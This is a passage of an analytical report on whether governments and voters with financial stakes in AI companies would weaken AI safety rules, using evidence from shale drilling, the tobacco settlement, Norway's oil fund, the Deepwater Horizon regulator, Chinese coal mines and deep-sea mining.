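Natural resources have also changed how members of the US Congress vote. In the 2000s, new drilling methods suddenly made it profitable to extract gas and oil from shale rock. Geology determined which districts had shale, so researchers can compare them with districts that didn't. *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict* (Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen, 2018) used the Marcellus Shale in the north-eastern United States to study how members of the House of Representatives voted. According to *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, research on districts with shale has found that their members are more likely to be Republican and vote more conservatively on the environment, civil rights and labour.

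*Voter Preferences and Political Change* (Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan, 2015) examines the energy booms that began in 2003. Afterwards Republicans gained votes, and a seat became nearly twice as likely to change hands, with Democrats always losing it. Politicians in close races voted somewhat more conservatively to keep their seats, but usually not enough to survive, so most of the political change came from voters replacing their representatives. A legislator who isn't swayed by AI dividends may therefore lose to a candidate who promises to protect those dividends.

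The change in votes on civil rights also complicates the idea that voters were protecting their gas income. They may have elected Republicans to protect that income and got the rest of the party's programme too. Possibly, though, hardly anyone changed their mind. The Journal of Politics Blog suggests that fracking may have changed who takes part in politics and so gave more influence to people who were already conservative.

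None of this isolates the effect of payments. A boom brings royalties to landowners, but it also brings jobs, higher wages and customers for local shops. An environmental rule can cost a drilling worker their whole income, but a royalty recipient only part of theirs. A researcher could separate the effect of royalties from that of jobs by comparing landowners who receive royalties but have no gas-related job with neighbours who have neither. As they stand, the shale results probably overstate the effect of an AI dividend, because most recipients would have no job in the AI industry and some would fear losing their current job to AI.

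### Legislators who own shares themselves

A legislator's own investments create a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose a senator owns $500,000 of AI shares and a testing rule would lower their price by 10%. The senator would lose $50,000 and would have one of the Senate's 100 votes on the rule. The citizen in the earlier example would lose $100 a year and have no vote on it.

It is hard to show that owning shares changes how legislators vote, because their political views can also affect whether they own shares. Kaustia and Torstila found that left-wing politicians, like left-wing voters, are less likely to own shares. Legislators who own bank shares and oppose bank regulation may have bought the shares because they already favored banks. Comparing members of the same party removes some of this problem, but they also disagree about banks. A member whose district depends on banking might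 own bank shares and also have thousands of constituents who oppose bank regulation.

A more convincing study would follow the same legislators while their holdings changed for reasons outside their control, such as an inheritance or a new law forcing all members to sell. If a member's votes changed soon afterwards while their party and district stayed the same, the shares would be a likely cause. Even this test could miss an effect, because a legislator who sells their shares may keep the outlook that came with owning them. In Israel, people whose holdings Jha and Shayo had closed out before the election still voted differently from the control group.

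### Would people who profit from AI stop disliking it?

In a June 2026 survey reported by Schena, about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund. They might want the shares because they distrust the companies. This result doesn't show whether they would still support strict safety rules once they owned the shares.

A basic check would be to compare opinions of AI among Americans with and without retirement accounts, which almost always include some AI investments. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who expects people to go on hating AI even if they profit from it proposes this in *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, but notes that people with such accounts tend to be richer and have more secure jobs. Going by the Finnish findings, the two groups also differ in their politics. But an opinion of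 AI is not the same as an opinion of a safety rule, so a better poll would ask about a particular rule and state what it would cost. Better still, researchers could repeat the English experiment with shares in AI companies.

The English results give some reason to doubt the commenter's guess. If people held on to their dislikes, Labour voters should have been harder to move than Conservatives. The estimated shift in economic values was larger among Labour voters, though the difference may be chance. Jha and Shayo's results fit the guess better. Religious voters in Israel changed their attitudes to peace about as much as secular voters did, but kept voting for much the same parties.

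The post that opened the forum thread raises the more hopeful possibility that public ownership might ease people's fear of corporate domination and so leave more room in public debate for other dangers, including the risk that AI destroys humanity. On this view, people could come to like the industry better and still become more willing to regulate it.

The commenter could be right that people would still dislike AI, but their support for safety rules could fall anyway. In England, most of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters remained after the experiment, yet support for investing national insurance money ended up 7.5 points higher among people with shares than among people without. A fall of that size would cut support for a safety rule from 55% to 47.5%. A passive dividend would probably move opinion less than six weeks of trading did, so the rules most at risk are those with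 only a narrow majority.

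## What happens when a treasury depends on income from a harmful product?

Voters may never notice that a safety rule has lowered their dividend, but a finance ministry has to replace any income it loses. Governments' long experience with cigarettes shows how this affects regulation, because many have tried to reduce smoking while collecting money from it. Every American state has settled with the tobacco companies, and most states receive yearly payments that fall when Americans smoke less.

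### How the tobacco settlement works

In the 1990s the states sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Four of the largest companies settled with 46 states in November 1998 under the Master Settlement Agreement. The other four states settled separately. The agreement requires the companies to make payments every year, with no end date, and early estimates put the total at about $206 billion by 2025. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2006), an audit for the US Congress, explains that each state receives a fixed percentage of a national total and may spend the money on anything.

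The companies' total payment to the states depends on how many cigarettes they ship. If shipments are 10% below their 1997 level, the payments fall by 9.8% (Johnson, Kioko and Abbas, 2013, *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending*). An inflation adjustment raises the payments by at least 3% a year. The original companies' shipments fell by about 38% between 1999 and 2011. Over those years, the two adjustments together would have cut a fixed payment by only about a tenth in cash, but by far more after inflation. The states received about $6 billion a year on average. By 2012 they had collected 23% less than they expected when they signed the settlement.

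The companies can recover the cost by raising prices, so the settlement works much like a tax on each packet. The states' attorneys general see this as an advantage. *States’ Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Helps Implement CDC Strategies*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists higher cigarette prices among the ways to reduce smoking. But the settlement also gives each state a financial stake in cigarette sales.

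That stake is smaller than it looks when a state acts alone. Suppose a state with 2% of the payments bans smoking in bars, and the ban lowers the national total by $50 million. The state loses $1 million and the other states lose the rest, while most of the health benefit goes to the state's own residents. Ordinary tobacco taxes give the state more to lose, because it loses the whole tax on every packet its residents stop buying. In the data that Johnson and colleagues use, the average state received $153 million a year from the settlement and $307 million from other tobacco revenue, presumably mostly taxes.

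The settlement also gives states a reason to protect the companies that pay them. If those companies lose market share because of the settlement, they may be able to pay less. GAO reported that in 2006 the companies were considering withholding as much as $1.1 billion on these grounds. A state can avoid the reduction by enforcing a law that makes manufacturers outside the settlement put money aside too. Such laws raise the price of cheap cigarettes, which is good for health, but they also make it harder for new companies to undercut the old ones. A government that took a share of sales from today's AI companies might likewise favour rules that burden newcomers.

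### How states sold their payments

Many states didn't want to wait for the money. A state would set up a separate corporation and sell it the right to future settlement payments. The corporation sold bonds to investors, passed the cash to the state, and repaid the investors as the tobacco money arrived. By 2006, GAO counted about 15 states that had raised money this way.

Ohio made the largest sale in 2007, trading all its tobacco payments for about $5 billion to build schools and cut taxes for the elderly. Its treasurer, Richard Cordray, argued that smoking bans, taxes or court decisions might shrink the payments, and that Ohio should pass that risk to someone else. His remarks appear in ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt*.

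A state that has sold all its tobacco settlement payments has much less settlement income to lose when people stop smoking. Jody Sindelar and Tracy Falba recommended such sales in 2004 to reduce states' conflict of interest. But Johnson and colleagues found that states that sold bonds backed by the payments spent less on preventing smoking than states that did not. New Jersey raised $3.5 billion in 2002 and 2003 and spent it on budget gaps within two years.

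From 2000 to 2005, the states together put only 3.5% of their settlement money, including the proceeds of bond sales, into tobacco control, and 22.9% into budget shortfalls. States that are short of cash tend to spend whatever money is available, so these figures are not evidence of a plan to keep people smoking.

The investors did badly partly because regulation went further than they had expected. According to ProPublica, smoking bans and large tax increases made sales fall each year at nearly twice the rate that forecasters had built into the deals. In one year cigarette consumption fell by 9.3%, about five times the forecast, which an analyst at the rating agency Fitch blamed on excise taxes (*Tobacco Payments Dip as Smokers Quit*, Asset Securitization Report). The first default came in June 2026, when a corporation that Nassau County in New York had set up missed a $36 million payment.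 Bloomberg's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026) attributes the falling sales partly to vaping.

### The states come to Philip Morris's aid

On 21 March 2003, Illinois judge Nicholas Byron ruled that Philip Morris had misled smokers into believing that "light" cigarettes were safer. He awarded the smokers $7.1 billion in compensation and the state of Illinois $3 billion in punitive damages, according to Madison Historical's *Price v. Philip Morris*. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee payment if it lost.

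Philip Morris told the state attorneys general that it could not afford the bond and was "presently uncertain" about its next settlement payment of about $2.5 billion, due on 15 April. In *Philip Morris Threatens to Cut Off State Settlement Payments*, Myers (2003), who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called this an attempt to get special protection.

In early April, 37 attorneys general asked Byron for a smaller bond that would avoid "any adverse effect on payments to the states" but still protect the Illinois smokers, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The National Conference of State Legislatures joined them. Christine Gregoire, Washington's attorney general, denied that she was bailing out the industry and said she wanted to keep taxpayers from bearing the cost of treating smokers again. California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’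 Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* reported that the attorneys general also warned Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment.

They argued that more than half of that year's settlement money paid for public health programmes. GAO's figures for 2003, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, show 24% going to health, 2% to tobacco control and 36% to budget shortfalls. The two counts may differ less than they seem to, since GAO included bond proceeds, which states often used to cover deficits. Either way, a good part of the threatened income paid for services unrelated to smoking.

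Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion on 14 April, a day before the payment was due. A higher court then ruled that he had to follow the usual formula, and he restored the $12 billion bond in August. In September the Illinois Supreme Court reduced it again, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*. Two years later the same court overturned the verdict itself, ruling that federal regulators had authorised the word "light", as the ABA Journal explains. The case was briefly revived but ended in 2015, and the smokers received nothing. The smaller bond may have saved the company from a severe cash shortage while it appealed, but it did not decide the case.

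About eight states capped appeal bonds by law at between $25 million and $100 million, according to FindLaw's *Why the Huge Recent Jury Verdict in a Tobacco Case*, and Philip Morris asked Illinois lawmakers for a cap too. Caps help any company that loses a large case, so the number of caps doesn't show that states adopted them to protect their tobacco income. But FindLaw's commentary mentions the states' dependence on that income as a reason to worry about bankrupting tobacco companies.

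Money doesn't explain every state's choice. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million according to the Los Angeles Times article *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, yet it seems not to have joined the filing. New York and Illinois also seem to have stayed out, though Illinois had $3 billion to gain if the verdict stood.

### What dependence did and did not prevent

States therefore helped the company through a financial threat while higher taxes and smoking bans were reducing its sales. These policies were largely compatible. A cigarette tax brings money to the treasury that imposes it. A smoking ban costs the treasury only a little each year and saves the state some money on medical care. But Philip Morris paid slightly more than half of the settlement money, so its bankruptcy could have stopped a large part of that income within weeks.

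The income was also modest, at about $31 per resident a year in the data Johnson and colleagues use. Losing it suddenly would have hurt state budgets, but no state relied on it as its main source of revenue.

This evidence can't show what states would have done without the payments, because all 50 had settled with the industry, leaving no states without tobacco money for comparison. Researchers could compare later taxes and smoking bans in states that sold all their payments with those in states that kept them. If dependence weakened regulation, the states that sold should have regulated more strictly afterwards, allowing for the budget troubles that led many of them to sell.

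### When the state owns the cigarette company

Some governments own all or part of a cigarette company. A state company makes nearly all the cigarettes sold in China, and Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco. When people in these countries stop smoking, the government loses profits as well as tax.

Researchers disagree about whether state ownership is a conflict of interest or an opportunity to reduce smoking. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* describes a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between a state tobacco company and public health. Ethiopia signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2004, but parliament took 11 years to pass the bill. For most of that time the state owned the country's only cigarette producer, and supporters of state ownership cited the tax revenue and jobs it provided. The paper also blames a lack of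 political commitment, and one country's experience isn't enough to tell whether that or state ownership mattered more.

A government may be just as slow to act where its ties to the industry are looser. In Bangladesh, officials drafted guidelines to keep the tobacco industry out of health policy, but the work stalled. Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'*, interviewed officials, campaigners, journalists and academics to find out why. They describe close relationships between government officials and tobacco companies, and extensive interference by the industry. Lobbying and ownership can produce the same delay, so it is hard to tell how much ownership adds.

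State ownership can also make it easier to reduce smoking, because a government that controls a cigarette company can raise prices, stop advertising and let the business shrink without having to persuade private shareholders to accept the loss. State monopolies in parts of Asia and the former Soviet Union did little to market their cigarettes or compete on price. When some of these countries opened their markets in the 1980s and 1990s, competition lowered prices and people smoked more. The monopolies had probably kept smoking lower because of habit and a lack of rivals rather than concern for health.

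A government with shares in an AI company probably could not copy this. The old monopolies could be sluggish because the state kept competitors out. An AI company that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival at home or abroad, and its public shareholders would then lose money too.

State ownership doesn't rule out regulation. Vietnam passed a tobacco harm prevention law in 2012, though the state owned most of the industry when the law was being drafted. *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011) found that the ministries of health, finance, and trade and industry all had key roles in the drafting. When a government has a stake in an industry, some officials are responsible for protecting the income and others for preventing the harm, so the outcome depends partly on which ministry has the final say.

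The simple model implies that a state owner would be more careful about harming customers at home than abroad. Japan's government shares in the profit when Japan Tobacco sells cigarettes in another country, but Japanese hospitals don't treat those smokers. A government that owned part of an AI company with many foreign users would likewise share in the profit from those users, while other countries dealt with the harm to them.

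### Did Norway's fund make it keep drilling?

Both sides in the dispute over public AI funds cite Norway. Its Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's petroleum income and holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore platforms since 1991, when hardly any country taxed carbon. But it also promises to "not dismantle but develop" its petroleum industry and still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Prospect offers this as a warning that countries with such funds become reluctant to regulate the source of their wealth.

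The warning is about the fund, but the government's financial stake in oil comes from the tax that feeds the fund. The fund invests abroad, in thousands of companies, so closing a Norwegian oil field would barely affect the value of its shares. But the government would lose the tax on that field, and Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. It would have that stake even if it had no fund and spent the money immediately. Having saved $2 trillion, Norway can probably afford to leave oil in the ground more easily than a country that has spent its oil income.

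Norway's oil industry might well have secured its licences without a fund. It employs many people, and whole coastal towns depend on it. Britain drilled its side of the North Sea for decades and never built a comparable fund. Denmark, whose oil industry is much smaller, ended new licensing rounds in 2020. These cases fit the idea that the size of the industry matters more than the fund. But a large industry brings both jobs and tax revenue, so these cases don't separate their effects.

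Norway's carbon tax is also weaker evidence of good regulation than its defenders think. As with Alaska's oil taxes, the money goes to the treasury, so a government that depends on oil income could tax carbon heavily and still want to keep drilling. Refusing a drilling licence, by contrast, raises no money, and the government loses 78% of the profit the field would have made.

Most of the damage from Norwegian oil also falls on other countries. Norway has about 0.07% of the world's people. If climate damage fell equally on everyone, a Norwegian government that received 78% of the profits and cared only about its citizens would accept a rule only if it prevented more than $1,000 of worldwide damage for each dollar of profit lost. Norway accepts some costly climate rules that don't meet this standard, so its voters and politicians evidently care about more than their own share of the profits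 and damage.

### Would AI income be more like tobacco money or oil money?

AI companies contribute only a small part of most governments' income today. Taxes on all companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022, compared with about 30% from oil in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025), which gives these figures, argues that AI could make rich countries resemble the oil states.

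Governments get much of their revenue by taxing people's work and spending. They therefore gain financially from schools, roads and fair courts, which make people more productive. If AI can do most jobs more cheaply, income will move from workers to the companies that own AI, and governments will tax those companies instead. Educating a child would then no longer raise future revenue. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of mineral-rich countries whose citizens are poor. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil states still need some workers, and oil eventually runs out.

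Oil states don't inevitably neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' welfare spending depends on the threats they see to their hold on power. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has shared the proceeds widely.

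This gives established democracies some reason for hope. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and they can strike. No oil state has tested whether a democracy keeps serving its citizens when their work is no longer worth paying for.

The intelligence curse concerns investment in people, and a government could neglect its schools while still regulating AI strictly. But the curse would also affect how much harm a government is willing to prevent. In the earlier example, a government with a 21% claim on AI profits and a 25% harm share required a rule to prevent at least 84 cents of harm per dollar of lost profit. If that government came to depend less on its citizens and counted only 10% of the harm as its own, it would require the rule to prevent at least $2.10 of harm per dollar. If its claim on profits also rose to 40%, it would require $4.

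A dividend would help citizens buy things, but it wouldn't make the government depend on them again. Legislators could reduce the payment, as Alaska's have. Voters might still protect it, as long as elections still decided who governs.

Where the harm occurs would probably affect which AI rules a government keeps. American states pay for some of the medical care for smokers' illnesses, so even a state that cared only about its budget would have a reason to discourage smoking. A government would have a similar reason to stop AI fraud against its own taxpayers, but less reason to restrict a system whose failures mostly hurt people abroad.

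An AI stakeholder would also lose more from delay than an oil state does. If Norway postpones drilling, the oil is still there. The Hoover Institution points out that AI isn't a natural resource and its value depends on continued innovation by private firms in competitive markets. A model that spends an extra year in testing may be obsolete by release, and a company can build the next one in another country. Governments that depend on AI profits would therefore have reason to fear testing periods in particular, even if they were content to tax the companies.

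The biggest difference between AI and tobacco may be how quickly the harm occurs. ProPublica quotes an estimate that smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year. Legislators could count the deaths, raise a tax, see whether people smoked less and raise it again, while their budgets adjusted to the falling income. There may be no deaths to count before an AI catastrophe, so a government would have to give up income it already depends on to prevent something that has never happened.

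Sudden losses of income are easier to foresee. If a few AI companies provided much of a government's revenue, any of them could warn, as Philip Morris did, that a ruling against it would stop its payments. The attorneys general responded to the Illinois verdict in a little over two weeks. A treasury that depended on a few AI companies would probably resist an order to withdraw a leading model more strongly than testing rules that tightened over ten years, even if both eventually cost it the same.

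## What happens when the regulator also owns the business or collects its revenue?

In the tobacco cases, different officials collected the money and protected public health, but governments sometimes have one agency both collect revenue and enforce safety rules. From 1982 to 2010, the US Minerals Management Service leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of what they produced, and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010, one of those rigs, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before the oil company BP capped its well in July.

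### Collecting royalties and inspecting rigs

A company that drills on the federal seabed pays the government for a lease and then pays a royalty, a percentage of the value of the oil it produces. Suppose an inspector finds a faulty valve on a platform that produces 50,000 barrels a day. With oil at $80 a barrel and a royalty of one-eighth, stopping production for repairs costs the government $500,000 a day in royalties, at least until the platform produces that oil later. Stricter equipment standards can also reduce government revenue, because companies bid less for leases when drilling will be expensive. The agency's director was responsible for both the revenue and the inspections.

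The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the agency had always had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the commission, said this had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

The commission also blamed a lack of expertise. The Interior Department, which ran the agency, had too few people qualified to inspect the drilling, as Maclean's reported in *‘Bad management’ caused Gulf spill*. Companies had moved into deeper water and more complicated rock, and the regulators hadn't kept up. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that a consultant warned six years before the disaster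 that the device meant to stop a blowout might not work in deep water, and that the agency required no changes. The agency also suppressed warnings from its own scientists that Arctic drilling could harm fish, polar bears and whales.

Revenue can't be the whole explanation either, because the agency was bad at collecting it. *Teapot Dome Revisited* (2009), a House Oversight Committee staff report from six months before the explosion, accused the Interior Department of squandering billions. The agency's best-known scandal, which Carrigan describes in *Reform in Real Time*, involved not rig inspectors but royalty staff, in a programme that took oil from companies instead of cash. Investigators accused 19 employees of misconduct and found that nine had taken gifts such as trips and event tickets, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. An agency that put revenue first would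 not have let its staff get so close to the companies that owed it money.

Carrigan puts more weight on pressure from politicians and the public to produce oil. From 1982 to 1995, the agency's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt with regulation. From 1996 to 2009, they testified at only one, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Congress still cared about revenue, which came up in 20 of the 41 hearings in the later period. But it was willing to give up revenue to get more drilling. In 1995 it waived royalties on many deep-water leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Record lease sales followed, so the government may have recovered some of that revenue.

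Voters had moved in the same direction. In 2001 the share of Americans who put the environment ahead of energy production was 16 percentage points larger than the share who put production first. By March 2010 production led by seven points. Offshore drilling had also spilled relatively little oil, about 121,000 barrels from the federal seabed in 35 years. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs generally don't cause spills.

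Political pressure for production therefore seems to best explain the agency's weak enforcement. The wish for revenue was part of that pressure, and the shortage of expertise made it easier for officials to believe that drilling was safe. A separate safety agency would probably have faced much of the same pressure, though its director would not have been responsible for the revenue.

### Splitting the agency and reuniting it

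The Interior Department broke up the agency in 2010 and 2011. One new office collected royalties, a second leased the seabed and reviewed environmental effects, and a third enforced safety rules. The commission's chairmen thought an early version of this plan didn't separate leasing from safety enough, because both divisions still reported to the same senior official.

Carrigan found that the split had little effect on how the staff worked together. He regards it as a largely symbolic response to public anger, which faded quickly. By March 2011, less than a year after the explosion, polls showed energy production nine points ahead of the environment as a public priority.

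No spill of similar size has happened in American waters since, but the agency had also gone nearly 28 years without one before it was split. The government also tightened its rules on well control and blowout prevention equipment, so even a clear improvement in safety wouldn't show that the split had worked.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, while the royalty office stayed separate. In its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department accepts that regulating drilling can conflict with collecting revenue from it. The department is less worried about combining leasing with safety because, it says, reviews of the disaster mainly blamed failures by companies rather than the agency's organisation.

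That account of the commission's findings is selective. The commission did trace the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, as Rusch explains in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. But it also blamed the regulator's failure to catch those mistakes partly on the agency's conflicting duties.

An industry association welcomed the merger, and its president told Rigzone that two overlapping agencies had caused delays and inconsistent decisions (*DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). Former investigators of the old agency warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leading Democrats in Congress had asked for an inquiry two days before Burgum signed the order (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

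Keeping the royalty office separate may matter less than it appears to, because that office collects what companies owe after the leasing staff have decided where they may drill. A recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades, as Schuler (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. The director who has to meet that schedule is now also responsible for safety. But reuniting the staff may change little if Carrigan is right that separating them had little effect.

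Regulators can also have a personal interest in staying on good terms with the industry. Matt Giacona, the new agency's acting director, was due to leave in early September for a job at Halliburton, the contractor that had overseen the sealing of BP's well (Patteson 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected his decisions, but separating revenue collection from safety regulation does not reduce this kind of incentive.

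### Nuclear power

A regulator can face a similar conflict with hardly any revenue at stake. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to help private companies develop nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The commission took no share of the companies' electricity sales, but its officials wanted the industry to succeed because building it up was their job, and the congressional committee that oversaw them wanted the same. In the early 1970s some of the commission's researchers doubted that the emergency cooling systems in reactors would work, and critics accused the commission of playing down the problem.

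Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and moved research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Many of the safety staff moved to the new regulator. In 1979, four years after the regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator.

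The regulator became much stricter after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much the split contributed. Political commitment to nuclear power explains the regulator's earlier weakness better than money does. Lack of expertise explains little of it, because the commission's own experts had raised the doubts.

### Do regulators go easier on public utilities?

Both cases involve a single agency, so they can't show how often public ownership weakens regulation. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared thousands of publicly and privately owned American facilities that do the same work. They followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water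 utilities. They accounted for differences between states and years, each facility's past violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Outcome | Facilities | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules in a year | Power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean air rules | Power plants and hospitals | 20% more likely | Yes |
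| Health violations | Water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report | Water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a violation | Power plants and hospitals | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after a violation | Power plants and hospitals | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a violation | Water utilities | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. In a typical state, a public water utility fails to test or report about one extra time every five or six years, and commits about one extra health violation every 50 years. The evidence that public facilities break more rules is stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less, since fines are the only punishment for which the difference is statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large sources of air pollution instead of only power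 plants and hospitals, the difference in violations was no longer significant.

The public facilities may also have had harder jobs. A public hospital often treats patients whom private hospitals turn away, and a town may have to run a waterworks that no company would buy. Local poverty statistics measure only part of this difficulty.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is political. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public one has to persuade elected officials to raise the money. Threats also work less well on a public body, because a regulator can't close a town's only waterworks and the town's residents ultimately pay any fine. Public bodies have political allies too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to build a dam in breach of environmental law, but Congress then exempted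 the dam. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had suspected in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

The Environmental Protection Agency and its state counterparts enforce these laws, while local governments own most of the public facilities, so the regulator makes no money when a town's waterworks breaks the law. The study is therefore better evidence that governments hesitate to punish other public bodies than that a financial stake weakens enforcement.

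Some of these problems would be smaller at an AI company with public shareholders. The company could raise its prices without a vote in the legislature, and a fine would still hurt its private shareholders. But like the Tennessee Valley Authority, it might find it easy to get an exemption.

### Deaths in Chinese companies and coal mines

In China, researchers have used workplace deaths to measure the harm from weak enforcement. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly listed companies and counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high government post. From 2008 to 2013, connected companies had 8.4 workplace deaths a year per 100,000 employees, compared with 2.4 at other companies, according to an NBER summary of the research, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*.

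Fisman and Wang's preferred estimate puts the death rate at connected companies two to three times as high as at unconnected companies. This estimate is meant to allow for the possibility that connected companies do more dangerous work. They find the same pattern when they compare a company with itself at different times.

Connected companies received fewer reports of major safety violations than other companies in years without a fatal accident, but just as many in years with one. Fisman and Wang conclude from this that connections help a company avoid the expense of complying with safety rules but don't protect it once somebody has died. After fatal accidents, connected companies lost value on the stock market and well-connected executives tended to leave.

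Inspectors seem to have found violations easily after a death, so lack of expertise is a poor explanation. The officials' careers mattered more, since the link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces that promoted safety regulators only if they met safety targets.

Coal mining gives more direct evidence about money. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) proposes that local governments that collude with mine owners let them use dangerous but profitable methods. Jia and Nie tested this on provincial records from 1995 to 2005, comparing death rates from 1998 to 2000, when local governments controlled mine safety, with those in the years before and after. Death rates were higher under local control. In the published version, Jia and Nie (2017) report that the increase was larger under regulators whose origins made collusion easier.

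A local official might tolerate a dangerous mine because it provides taxes and jobs, the owner is a friend, or the owner pays bribes. Death rates alone can't show which motive applied, but criminal cases show that officials sometimes took bribes. When 81 miners died in one county in July 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner hide the accident. Investigators later found that the county head had taken 3.21 million yuan (about $410,000) in bribes over the previous two years, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry*.

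Some Chinese officials owned shares in coal mines, and in 2005 the central government ordered them to give up these shares. This is probably the closest any government has come to testing what happens when regulators lose a stake in a dangerous industry. Deaths in the country's coal mines fell steeply over the following decade, but the government also closed thousands of small mines and strengthened inspections, so the effect of the order is unclear.

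Officials without shares could still take bribes. In the first nine months of 2006, prosecutors brought corruption cases against seven senior mine-safety officials in Shanxi, the largest coal-producing province, though some of the offences may have predated the order. Shanxi later forced mining companies to merge, partly to improve safety and partly to stop corrupt officials from profiting from private mines. In *Bone and Blood*, China Labour Bulletin had already described a "tangled web of collusion" between mine owners and local officials. In a later article, it doubted that nationalising the mines would be enough to make them safe.

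These coal mines give the strongest evidence of any case here that money weakened enforcement, but the money went to individual officials rather than to the public. An official who takes a $100,000 bribe keeps all of it, while one who protects $100,000 of tax revenue might get only a slightly larger budget. The Chinese evidence is therefore more relevant to an AI regulator who personally owns AI shares than to one whose government owns them.

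### The International Seabed Authority

The closest international parallel to sharing AI profits is a plan to share the income from mining the deep seabed. Parts of the ocean floor hold lumps of rock rich in manganese and cobalt. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994, makes these minerals the common heritage of humankind where they lie beyond national waters. It also created the International Seabed Authority, which now has 172 members. The Authority is supposed to license mining companies, collect payments from them, share the proceeds among states and protect the marine environment. The treaty also provides for the Authority to have its own mining company, which it could one day have to regulate.

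The Authority has little to share so far. It has issued 31 exploration contracts but has never approved commercial mining, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). After the Authority's council met in March 2026, A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) listed benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation among the questions that members had still not settled. The Authority's annual session ended in July without agreement on the mining rules. More than 45 countries now support a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental effects, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

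Those countries are willing to postpone income they would share in, but most of them would probably receive very little. If mining brought in $1 billion a year and the Authority divided it equally, each member would get about $6 million. Some countries might also lose money from seabed mining because they mine the same metals on land. These countries' support for a moratorium is therefore weak evidence of how a country with a large share of the profits would vote.

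A few small states have much more to gain. Companies need a member state to sponsor their exploration contracts. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company and expects payments if mining begins. In 2021 it used a clause in the treaty's rules to give the Authority two years to finish the mining regulations. Other members had enough votes to resist, and the deadline passed without an agreement. Nauru's action still fits the simple model, in which a state with a large share of the profit and a small share of the harm wants weaker or faster regulation.

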